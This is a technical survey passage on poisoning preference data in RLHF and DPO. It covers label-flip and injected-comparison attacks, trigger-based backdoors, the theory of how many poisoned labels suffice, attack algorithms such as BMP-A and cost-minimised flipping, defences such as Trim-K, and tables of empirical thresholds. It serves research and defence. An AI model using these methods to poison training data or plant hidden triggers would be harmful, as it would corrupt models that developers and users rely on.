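The simulated raters always compare a single action in a single cell with moving down from the centre. The setting is tabular, meaning the learner treats each of the 605 combinations of cell and action (121 × 5) as a separate case. The simulation does not use a language model.

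The agent mostly moved right without the attack and mostly moved down under it. The number of attacked trajectories (here, cell–action pairs) grew more slowly than the total number played.

### How small is the attack?

The number of attacked pairs has to level off because the interface stores each answer. At most 484 pairs can ever need an attack, since there are 121 cells and four actions other than "down" in each. The true number is lower because five steps from the centre reach only part of the grid. Yang and colleagues report a run of 25 million actions for their defence, and 484 is about 0.002% of that.

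But each attacked pair involves m comparisons. The theorem about the attack gives m only up to a constant factor. The one about the defence gives an explicit formula, which also applies when there is no attacker:

m = 256 d log(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²)

The simulation uses d = 605, δ = 0.01, α = 0.196 and ε₀ = 0.0025, where ε₀ sets how accurate the rewards must be. Putting these in gives:

m = 256 × 605 × log(242,000) / (0.0025² × 0.196²) ≈ 1,920,000 / 0.00000024 ≈ 8 × 10¹²

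That is 8 trillion comparisons for one action in one cell, which is about a thousand for every person alive and about 300,000 times the number of actions in the 25-million-action run. A simulation can draw the average of 8 trillion coin tosses as a single random number, but no company could collect that many labels.

The attack is large relative to the number of comparisons requested. If the interface presents all 605 pairs, the attacker redraws the results for 484 of them (80%). A redrawn result differs from the true one about half the time, so roughly 41% of all labels change.

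Some of these flips are unnecessary. The attacker could create the same impression by turning just enough wins into losses, which would change about 11% of the labels. Leaving the other actions alone and making "down" look slightly better than "right" would change only about 3%. These percentages don't depend on m. A learner that used fewer comparisons could still distinguish "right" from "up" with tens of thousands per pair, and the attacker would then flip far fewer labels but the same percentage of them.

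Training for longer to get a better policy doesn't help either. For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues' bounds on the number of episodes and the number of comparisons both grow like 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the comparisons outnumber the episodes by a factor of d / (Hα²), which is about 3,000 on this grid.

With UCB and RUCB, the altered share of feedback on the target shrinks because unaltered feedback keeps arriving. The preference-to-reward interface collects a block of comparisons for each new trajectory and then collects no more for it, so the altered share of those labels does not shrink.

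Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their interface needs many comparisons and propose another algorithm that needs fewer. It uses one comparison per round, on a trajectory from its current policy. Once an attacker has steered that policy to the target, they should need to alter few further labels, much as with a bandit. Yang and colleagues attacked only the interface, not this second algorithm.

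### A budget for each trajectory

The defence in the same paper assumes that the attacker can alter at most C of the m comparisons for any one trajectory. The robust interface raises each recorded win rate a little before converting it into a reward:

adjusted win rate = win rate + γ × (1 − win rate), where γ = C / (C + m)

Low win rates rise the most because they are the most likely to result from the attack, and the higher rewards encourage the agent to explore. The learner must also collect either the m comparisons given above or 32C√d / (αε₀), whichever is larger. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent then learns a near-optimal policy under the true rewards.

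The adjustment is the same for every trajectory, so it never changes which of two trajectories has the higher win rate. The protection must come from the second requirement, which keeps C tiny compared with m. With the simulation's parameters, the attacker may alter at most one in 1.6 million of each trajectory's comparisons. Doubling the attacker's budget also doubles the minimum number of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons never raises that share.

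The simulated attacker had this maximum budget, about 5 million flips out of 8 trillion. The defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended agent that nobody attacked. But the undefended agent would almost certainly have withstood this attack too, because the flips could move a win rate by less than one part in a million, while the win rates of "right" and "up" differ by more than two percentage points. The attacker who took over the agent in the first simulation changed about half the answers on every pair it attacked, roughly 800,000 times the share the defence permits.

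## How many labels does theory require when the dataset is fixed?

An attacker who wants to change a model's ordinary behaviour usually has to corrupt a constant share of a fixed dataset, so the number of labels they must corrupt grows in proportion to the dataset's size. An attacker who uses a trigger may need to corrupt only a constant number of labels, however large the dataset is. The difference comes from how many clean comparisons contradict what the attacker wants the model to learn.

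### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a dataset contains a single prompt with two answers, A and B. It holds n labels, and 75% of them prefer A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the reward difference that predicts this share:

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

The attacker wants the model to score B above A. A has 75% of the labels, and the estimate changes sign once that share falls below 50%, so the attacker has to flip more than 25% of all labels. That means 251 flips in a dataset of 1,000 and 250,001 in a dataset of a million. An attacker who adds labels instead needs about twice as many. In a dataset of n labels, B has 0.25n and A has 0.75n, so B needs more than 0.5n new labels, which is more than a third of the enlarged dataset.

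A bandit soon stops collecting honest feedback on options that look bad, but a fixed dataset contains all the honest votes for A from the start. Training counts every one of these votes against the attacker's labels.

The share of labels the attacker must flip depends on how lopsided they are. If 51% prefer A, flipping just over 1% is enough, but if 95% do, the attacker must flip just over 45%. The share also depends on how many comparisons affect the targeted behaviour. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern dangerous requests, that raters preferred the refusal in 75% of those, and that the other 98,000 don't affect how the model handles such requests. The attacker then needs just over 500 flips, or 0.5% of the dataset. That share stays the same as the dataset grows, so with ten times as much data and the same mix, the attacker would need just over 5,000 flips.

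### A trigger that no clean label contains

Now give the attacker a nonsense word that no honest prompt contains. Suppose the reward model can detect the word and scores the two answers as follows:

r(A) − r(B) = w on ordinary prompts

r(A) − r(B) = w + u on prompts with the trigger

The n clean labels fix w at about 1.10. They don't affect u, because none comes from a prompt with the trigger. The attacker adds m comparisons on triggered prompts, all marked as preferring B. Without opposing labels, even one comparison is enough in principle, because the model fits it better as u falls, so training keeps lowering u.

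Theoretical work usually adds a penalty to the loss that keeps parameters from growing without limit, here (λ/2) × u². Suppose the attacker wants the model to favour B by three to one on triggered prompts, so that w + u = −1.10 and u = −2.20. At that point the model still gives A a probability of 0.25, and the m comparisons push u down with a strength of 0.25m. The penalty pushes it back up with a strength of 2.20λ. The two balance when:

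m = 2.20λ / 0.25 ≈ 8.8λ

With λ = 1, nine comparisons are enough, whether the dataset has a thousand clean labels or a million.

That calculation adds up the loss over all comparisons, but many training set-ups average it instead. If λ stays the same, the penalty then counts for more relative to each comparison as the dataset grows, and m has to be about 8.8λ × n, or 0.9% of the dataset when λ = 0.001. So even when a trigger removes the opposing labels, m can still grow in proportion to n if developers average the loss and keep λ fixed.

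With a badly chosen trigger, the attacker again has to overcome opposing labels. If the trigger is an everyday word found in 1% of clean prompts, and 75% of the labels on those prompts prefer A, the attacker has to flip just over a quarter of those labels, or about 0.25% of the dataset, to make the majority prefer B.

Flipping labels can't plant a new trigger, because the trigger word has to be in the prompts first. The attacker must edit prompts or add comparisons, like the malicious annotator Rando and Tramèr imagine.

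### Many prompts at once

Real datasets contain many prompts, and a label on one affects the model's answers to others. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues work out what flips do in this case for a simplified form of DPO called log-linear DPO. The model is:

π(y | x) ∝ exp(θ · ψ(x, y))

Here ψ(x, y) is a fixed vector of d numbers, called features, that describes a prompt x and an answer y. Its length is at most 1. Training adjusts only θ, a vector of d weights. Training a real language model also changes the features, but keeping them fixed lets us calculate the effect of a flip exactly.

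Each comparison pushes θ toward the recorded winner, along the difference between the two answers' features. The push has strength β(1 − p), where p is the probability the current model gives to the recorded preference. Flipping the label reverses the direction and changes the strength to βp. If p is 0.9, a push of 0.1β one way becomes a push of 0.9β the other way. The total change is β times the feature difference, whatever the model has learned so far.

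Training ends where the gradient of the loss, including the penalty term, is zero. To make it end at a target θ†, the attacker computes g†, the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, and looks for label flips that cancel it exactly. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, so the attacker must find the smallest subset of n given vectors that sums to −g†. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

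There is a simple lower limit on the size of the subset. Two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so no flip shifts the gradient by more than 2β:

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

In the one-prompt example, let A's feature be 1 and B's be −1, and suppose the reference model assigns both the same probability. At a tie, p is ½, so each label pushes with a strength of β × ½ × 2 = β. A has 0.5n more votes than B, so ‖g†‖ = 0.5nβ and the limit is 0.25n, the same as the limit from counting votes.

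The number of flips normally grows with n because g† has one term for every comparison. If new comparisons come from the same sources as the old ones, the average term approaches a fixed vector, and the total is about n times that vector. The terms nearly cancel at the clean solution, leaving only enough to offset the penalty, but at most other points their total grows in proportion to n, so the limit is a constant share of the data.

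The exception is a target that differs from the clean solution only in a direction along which no clean pair of answers differs, as with the trigger. The clean comparisons contribute the same gradient at both points, so only the penalty term remains in g†, and it doesn't grow with n. Flipping existing labels can't cancel this term, because no flip changes the gradient in that direction.

Yang and colleagues point out that a small β weakens each flip, so cancelling a given g† takes more flips. However, the pushes from the clean comparisons also contain β. In the one-prompt example β drops out, so the answer is 25% at any β.

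The limit assumes the best case for the attacker, in which all flips shift the gradient in the same direction. If K flips of equal strength act in perpendicular directions, their combined shift is only √K times that of one flip. Yang and colleagues use this to derive tests that can prove, for a particular dataset and target, that no attack with K flips will work. A dataset that fails the tests may still be safe.

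The same result holds for a reward model that is linear in fixed features. For a neural network, the change in the gradient from flipping a label depends on the current parameters, so an attacker can make the gradient zero at the target but can't be sure that training will end there.

### Adding comparisons

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds comparisons and can construct answers with any feature difference. If there are no other data, only the penalty opposes the attacker. Let ω† be the weights of a linear reward model that leads to the target behaviour. The attacker can then succeed with this many comparisons, rounded up:

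λ‖ω†‖² / 0.28

The constant 0.28 is the largest value of x / (1 + eˣ), and it limits how much one comparison can contribute. A pair of answers with a bigger feature difference has a larger effect on the model at first, but the model fits it sooner and the effect shrinks. With λ = 1 and ‖ω†‖ = 3, the attacker needs at most 33 comparisons. For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form, based on the distance between the target and the reference model. An attacker with a good trigger is in a similar position, since the clean data has practically no effect on the attack.

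With n clean comparisons already in the dataset, their upper bound for single answers to prompts becomes:

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.28

The second term is linear in n, and for n = 10,000 the formula gives more than 215,000 added comparisons. That many are enough, but the attacker may need fewer, because the linear term comes from a worst case in which every clean comparison opposes the target as strongly as possible. If the clean data already lead to the target, the attacker doesn't need to add any.

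Only the DPO analysis has a lower bound for a dataset that already contains clean comparisons. Leaving out the tolerance for near misses, it is roughly:

added comparisons ≥ λ × (distance from reference to target)² / 0.28 − n

The bound falls as the clean dataset grows, because it takes the number of comparisons any dataset would need to produce the target and subtracts all the clean ones, as if every one of them helped the attacker. With λ = 1 and a distance of 20, the first term is about 1,440, so for any larger dataset the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only for distant targets or small datasets, and argue that real targets tend to be distant. But for any fixed distance, a large enough dataset still makes the bound negative. They also use the bound to argue that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF with a separate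 reward model as the target moves away from the reference, and that argument fails for large datasets too.

Later work sometimes overstates what the paper proves. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker needs poisoned pairs with "size scaling linearly with the original dataset". In their paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they write more cautiously that the attack may need a large poisoned set.

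Most untriggered attacks do face a linear requirement, but for a simpler reason. In log-linear DPO, an added comparison with ordinary features contributes a gradient of norm at most 2β, so the attacker must add at least ‖g†‖ / (2β) comparisons. The same lower bound applies to flips, and it grows with n whenever ‖g†‖ does.

### Finding the cheapest flips

Yang and colleagues give two algorithms for choosing flips. BMP-A (binary matching pursuit attack) greedily picks the comparison whose shift lines up best with the total still needed, subtracts that shift, and repeats until little is left or the budget runs out. BAL-A (binary-aware lattice attack) is meant to find the fewest flips. It allows whole-number multiples of each shift, which turns the task into finding the nearest point on a regular grid, and penalizes using any comparison more than once. On a problem with 50 comparisons, BAL-A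 took 0.69 seconds and BMP-A about 0.00014 seconds. BAL-A also slows down quickly as the dataset grows.

They tested both algorithms on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. They chose seven of 50 comparisons at random, calculated the gradient total that flipping them would cancel, and set that total as the algorithms' target. Both algorithms found exactly those seven. In a larger test with ten planted flips among 401 comparisons, BMP-A found more of the flips when the comparisons had dissimilar feature differences.

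These tests show that the algorithms can recover a small attack when one exists. The researchers chose the rates of 14% and 2.5%, so we can't infer from those rates how many flips an attacker would need for a target chosen for its behaviour.

Models retrained on BMP-A's flips stayed close to the target even when BMP-A had picked some wrong comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows why different flips can have the same effect. A reward model that is linear in d fixed features depends on the labels only through d totals, one for each feature. Each total is the sum of that feature's differences over the comparisons, weighted by the labels. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

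In the one-prompt example, the only total is the number of votes for A. An attacker who flips 300 votes from A to B and 50 from B to A gets the same model as one who flips 250 from A to B, but makes 100 more flips.

With many features, the attacker can start from any set of flips that works and search for the cheapest set with the same totals. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker change each comparison's label by a fraction, as if several annotators had judged it and the attacker controlled some of them. Let cᵢ be the change in the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in comparison i, and Δφᵢ the feature difference between the two answers. The problem is then:

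minimise the sum of |cᵢ|, keeping the sum of cᵢ × Δφᵢ fixed and every share between 0 and 1

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The attacker then rounds the fractions to whole labels.

Kusaka and colleagues also give lower and upper bounds on the minimum. They keep only the part of the original changes that affects the reward model, which gives one number per comparison. The lower bound is the sum of the squares of these numbers, divided by their largest absolute value. In the one-prompt example, every number has an absolute value of 0.25, so the lower bound is 0.0625n / 0.25 = 0.25n. The upper bound is the sum of the absolute values, if all shares stay between 0 and 1. In simulations, the two bounds differed by a factor of three to four.

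The savings depend on having many more comparisons than features, because each feature adds an equation that the new flips must satisfy. In the simulations they appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on language models, starting from an existing attack that makes answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips | Remaining flip rate |
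|---|---|---|---|
| SOCIAL-REASONING-RLHF | 3,820 | none | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% | 4.3–4.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% | 3.5–4.0% |

The three models had between 3,072 and 5,120 features. Kusaka and colleagues trained them fully with DPO, which changes the features, so the theory was only an approximation. The attack with fewer flips was also weaker on HH-RLHF. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, it made answers 27% longer on average, while the original attack made them 55% longer. Part of the reduction in flips therefore came from making the attack weaker. The method also searches only for flips that reproduce the original attack's reward model, and some other reward model might lengthen answers just as much with fewer flips.

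Kusaka and colleagues prove that, if the features stay fixed, adding more never reduces the number of label flips needed to reach a given target. This doesn't mean that models with more features are safer from triggers, because a model needs a suitable feature to distinguish a trigger from ordinary text. If training can also change the features, the equations might in the worst case reduce to one, and the attack could need far fewer flips. They consider this case too pessimistic for real training.

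### What a limited number of flips can do

Theory can also work in reverse, from a number of flips to the most damage they can cause. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) does this for log-linear DPO with at most K flips among n comparisons.

K flips change the average gradient by at most 2βK/n. How far this moves the trained weights depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises around its lowest point. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction that training explores, the weights move by at most:

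2βK / (μn)

An attacker who wants to move the learned reward parameters by a distance D must flip at least a share μD / (2β) of the labels. With fixed features and a steady source of data, μ doesn't shrink as the number of labels n grows, so neither does this share. The share can still be tiny if few of the compared answers differ in the attacker's target direction.

Yang and colleagues used 160,000 SHP comparisons with 384 features to test a demanding target, one as far from the reference model as the clean solution but in the opposite direction. They allowed BMP-A to flip 30% of the labels, or 48,000, which cancelled all but 9.4% of the gradient at the target. In 35,256 comparisons the two answers had identical features, so flipping those labels would have had no effect. The flips made up 38% of the remaining comparisons. After training on the altered data, the weights were 30.7 from the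 clean solution, while the target was 40.3 from it.

This shows that an attacker can nearly reach an extreme target at a 30% rate, but not that the attacker needs a rate that high. Yang and colleagues chose the rate as a severe stress test. In the one-prompt example, the mirror image would turn 75% support for A into 25%, which requires flipping 50% of the labels.

They also compared three ways of choosing 48,000 labels to flip: at random, on the comparisons with the largest feature differences, and with BMP-A. The table shows how far, in KL divergence, each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data with ordinary DPO.

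| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Largest differences | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

By this measure, BMP-A's flips moved ordinary DPO seven times as far as random flips did. The method that corrects for random noise performed best against random flips but worst against BMP-A's.

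Trim-K, one of the paper's defences, removes the K comparisons with the largest feature differences, where a flip could do the most damage. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. It removed every false label when the attacker had flipped exactly those comparisons, but only 42% of BMP-A's flips. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

Both versions require the developer to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards useful data. With K set to 48,000 and no attack, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018. In further tests on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback-Binarized, the versions with a penalty stayed closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO did when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. At lower flip rates, the defences could change the model more than the attack did.

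## How much poisoned data have experiments needed?

Researchers have corrupted reward models by poisoning as little as 0.3% of the comparisons. Corrupting language models has usually taken 1% to 5%, whether developers trained them against a reward model or with DPO. Attempts to reverse a model's ordinary behaviour without a trigger have taken 25% or more. Most of the well-known figures come from 2023 and 2024 experiments on models of about seven billion parameters, such as Llama 2, which newer models have long surpassed.

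Each figure is the lowest poisoning rate at which the researchers tried an attack and judged it successful. If an attack fails at 1% and works at 4%, and nobody tried a rate in between, the figure is 4%, even though 1.5% might have been enough.

### Reward models

Rando and Tramèr used the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Their attacker is the malicious annotator described earlier, who can add a trigger to prompts and choose labels but cannot write the answers. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 4%, 5% or 10% of the comparisons, then trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

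Rando and Tramèr measured success by adding the trigger to about 2,200 test comparisons and counting how often the reward model scored the harmless answer higher. The smaller model's rate fell from 73.3% without poisoning to 42.5% with 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, poisoned. The larger model's rate fell from 76.3% to 45.1%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack.

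Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to push accuracy below 50%, which means the reward model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. This was far from a complete reversal of its judgements, which would give an accuracy of about 27%. The smaller model came close to that only at 4% or 5%. Since 0.5% was the lowest rate tested, an even lower rate might be enough to push accuracy below 50%.

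The 0.3% figure comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker can only flip labels, uses no trigger, and wants the reward model to score one particular answer very high or very low. They trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, which has about 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. In the hardest test, they tried to make the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest outscore the others. About 90 flips achieved this completely, and lowering the score of the answer it scored highest was just as easy.

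Wu and colleagues attribute this result to the dataset, which contains a limited set of prompts and many identical answers. An attacker can corrupt most of the evidence about the target answer by flipping the comparisons that involve copies of it or very similar answers. There are also far fewer clean labels about one answer than about harmful answers in general, so the attacker has much less clean data to counteract.

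The researchers ran the language experiment only once because of its cost. They also attacked reward models for simulated robots, where the same kind of attack needed far more poisoned data. For a hopping robot, the success rate passed 60% with 5% of the labels flipped and reached about 90% with 10% flipped. For two other robots, it was just over 50% with 10% flipped. The 0.3% figure is therefore the best case for the attacker.

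### Language models trained against a reward model

A poisoned reward model does harm only if the poisoning also affects the language model trained against it. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train Llama 2 models of both sizes against their poisoned 7B reward models. They reused the same prompts for PPO, so the trigger appeared in this stage too. Each trained model answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers.

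Poisoning 4% of the comparisons was not enough for the attack to work. At 5%, or about 2,130 comparisons, both sizes of model gave clearly more harmful answers when the trigger was present, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Poisoning only conversations about murder worked at 3%, but the harmful behaviour then spread little to other topics. The general attack also worked at 3% with a second pass of PPO, though the effect was weaker.

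In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose the milder goal of making a model give longer answers, which cost more because companies charge for language models by the amount of text. The attacker can read the whole dataset but can only flip labels. Their method, RankPoison, selects comparisons to flip where raters preferred the shorter answer and the flip would do little damage to the model's safety training. They applied it to about 330,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, trained a reward model on the poisoned data, and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against that reward model.

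The experiments used poisoning rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. An attack counted as successful if the poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean model on more than half of the test prompts. The attack failed at 1% and needed at least 3%, or about 9,900 flips. At 5%, the poisoned model's answer was longer on 73% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (pieces of words).

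A model that gives the longer answer on slightly more than half of prompts could be doing so by chance, because two clean models trained separately would each give the longer answer about half the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% attack on another model, OPT-6.7B, they got longer answers on 50.2% of prompts. They also poisoned 5% of the data to encourage exclamation marks in LLaMA-7B, and the share of answers containing them rose from under 2% to 76%. The effect of the same poisoning rate can therefore depend heavily on the model and the goal.

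To plant praise or criticism of a company or group, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 comparisons to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (1%) and 2,000 to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also added the attacker's answers to the examples for the first fine-tuning stage, using 2,000 for Stanford Human Preferences and 1,000 for HH-RLHF.

Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced PPO with a simpler method called Best-of-N. The language model, an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, wrote 32 answers to each prompt. A smaller reward model picked the best one, and the language model then trained on those picks. They called an attack successful if, after three rounds, at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and that share had been rising.

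By that measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In all six attempts to plant praise through HH-RLHF, more than 99% of top-ranked answers praised the target, whatever the prompt was about. Five of the six failures were attempts to plant criticism.

The attack works at 1% without a trigger, probably because the clean data contains little that would teach a reward model to mark down praise for Pfizer or Shell. Hardly any clean comparison includes an answer with such praise. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested smaller injections only on the reward models, so rates below 1% might have been enough to poison the language models.

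Wu and colleagues also measured their attack's effect on a language model, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. Without poisoning, the model chose that answer less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, or about 300, it chose the answer 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99% of the time.

A newer experiment was less favourable to the attacker. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) found that poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect after PPO, even at a rate of 5%. It tested Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same part of HH-RLHF as Rando and Tramèr and a similar triggered attack.

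Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned examples in the earlier fine-tuning stage, which the 2026 experiment did not do at first. They did this for simplicity and write that the attack works without it. In the 2026 experiment, the 5% attack started to work on the larger models once the researchers also poisoned about 90 fine-tuning examples, 2% of those in which the model refuses a harmful request. On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the attack still failed, as it did at a poisoning rate of 10%.

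### Language models trained with DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025; preprint 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested DPO on the 42,537 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% or 5% of the data, then had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 200 prompts for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

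When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the poisoned comparisons at random, the triggered attack needed 4–5% of the data to be poisoned. On Llama 2, the average rating was about 2 at 1%, much the same as at 0.1%. At 4% it was between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on how many times the model had gone through the data. They tested no rates between 1% and 4%, so the true threshold could be anywhere in that range. When they used a clean model to help choose the comparisons, poisoning 0.5% produced a rating similar to the one at 4% after five passes through the data.

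The 2026 experiment found a lower threshold for DPO with random choice. When the trigger was present, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 92.8% of 250 harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and with all of them at 2% (about 850 comparisons).

The researchers reached 100% with only 1% of the preference data when they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, or about 22 examples. When the attacker poisoned only those examples, clean DPO training removed their effect. A poisoning rate for the preference data alone can therefore understate how much the attacker poisoned.

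In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) show most clearly how much the outcome depends on the model. They ran the same DPO attack on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen company, politician or political topic whenever a prompt ends with a certain common sentence. For every model, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and measured how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean one did.

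Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Size did not explain the differences. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 29 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 16 at 3 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Newer models were not consistently more resistant either. The increase fell from 67 points for Llama 2 7B to 43 for Llama 3 8B and 18 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen-2.5-14B was nearly as vulnerable as Qwen-1.5-14B.

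The target mattered as much as the model. The attack raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B mentioned Donald Trump by 96 percentage points, but raised its rate for Tesla by only 4. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the increase was 78 points for Starbucks and 2 for Trump. If Fu and colleagues had tested only one model with one target, they could have concluded that 3% poisoned data was ample or that it had almost no effect, depending on which pair they chose.

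A higher rate does not guarantee success either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a test in which 10% of the DPO data was poisoned. After training, Pythia-2.8B preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B in 99.6%. But this preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote to new prompts. This may be because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write the preferred one.

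*DPOison-VL* (2026) extends these attacks to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that takes images as input. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack kept working through five passes of DPO, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

### Reversing ordinary behaviour

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral 7B more harmful on ordinary prompts by flipping labels without adding a trigger. This took far more data than the triggered attacks. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen with the help of a clean model, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Even triggered attacks with randomly chosen comparisons worked much better than flipping the labels chosen with the clean model.

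The often-quoted figure of 25% for untriggered attacks therefore holds only if the attacker can choose well which labels to flip. Flipping a random half of the labels makes each one equally likely to be right or wrong, so the data no longer contains information about which answers are harmless.

The earlier example with one prompt and two answers also gave 25% for an attacker who flips only the labels that oppose the target. Real datasets mix easy and hard comparisons, so the close match may be partly luck.

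Researchers who test defences against untriggered flips tend to start at high rates. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, covers rates from 10% to 40% on a dataset about emotions. Yang and colleagues mostly used 20–30% in the tests of Trim-K described earlier. These experiments show how well a defence works under heavy attack, but they can't reveal a threshold below their lowest rate.

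Untriggered attacks can have very different goals. Making a model praise Pfizer required poisoning 1% of one dataset, while making a model harmful in general required poisoning at least 25% of another. The second attack had to overcome a dataset designed to teach harmlessness.

### The thresholds side by side

The threshold in each experiment lies between the highest poisoning rate that failed and the lowest that worked. Where the researchers reported no failure, the threshold could be anywhere below the lowest rate that worked. Poison counts are approximate.

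| Experiment | Training | Trigger | Comparisons | Highest rate that failed | Lowest rate that worked | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, one answer | Reward model only | No | 30,000 | None reported | 0.3% | 90 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | Yes | 42,537 | None reported | 0.5% | 212 |
| Wu and colleagues, one answer | Full RLHF | No | 30,000 | None reported | 1% | 300 |
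| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | Best-of-N | No | 349,000 | None reported | 1% | 3,500 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Best-of-N | No | 44,000 | None reported | 4.6% | 2,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | PPO | No | 330,000 | 1% | 3% | 9,900 |
| Rando and Tramèr, one topic | PPO | Yes | 42,537 | None reported | 3% | 1,280 |
| Rando and Tramèr, all topics | PPO | Yes | 42,537 | 4% | 5% | 2,130 |
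| *Sequential Data Poisoning*, preference data only | PPO | Yes | 42,500 | 5% | None | – |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning*, preference data only | DPO | Yes | 42,500 | None reported | 1.5% | 640 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random choice | DPO | Yes | 42,537 | 1% | 4% | 1,700 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen examples | DPO | Yes | 42,537 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 212 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen examples | DPO | No | 42,537 | None reported | 25% | 10,600 |

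*PoisonBench* is missing from the table because its 3% attack worked on some models and failed on others, so no single threshold describes it.

The rows would be in a different order if they were sorted by the number of poisoned comparisons instead of the rate. Wang and colleagues needed a rate of 3%, compared with 5% for Rando and Tramèr's general attack, but they needed more than four times as many poisoned comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned a much smaller share of the Stanford data than of HH-RLHF, but they injected more comparisons into the Stanford data.

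### How the scoring moves a threshold

The figure in each row also depends on how the researchers defined a successful attack. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model counts as corrupted at 0.5% poisoned data if the standard is an accuracy below 50% on triggered prompts, but would count as corrupted only at 5% if the standard were below 30%.

Other results are just as sensitive to the threshold for success. Of the 24 attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues, 18 met their 10% standard, but only ten would meet a 90% standard. In *PoisonBench*, the 3% attack raised mentions of the target by at least ten points on average in 16 of the 22 models, and by at least 50 points in only five.

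Researchers also measure different things. A reward model's accuracy shows which of two existing answers it prefers, whereas a compliance rate depends on what a language model writes. The 10% test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* would look like a near-perfect attack by reward model accuracy but a limited one by compliance rate. A moderate average harmfulness rating from GPT-4 could mean many mildly harmful answers or a few extremely harmful ones.

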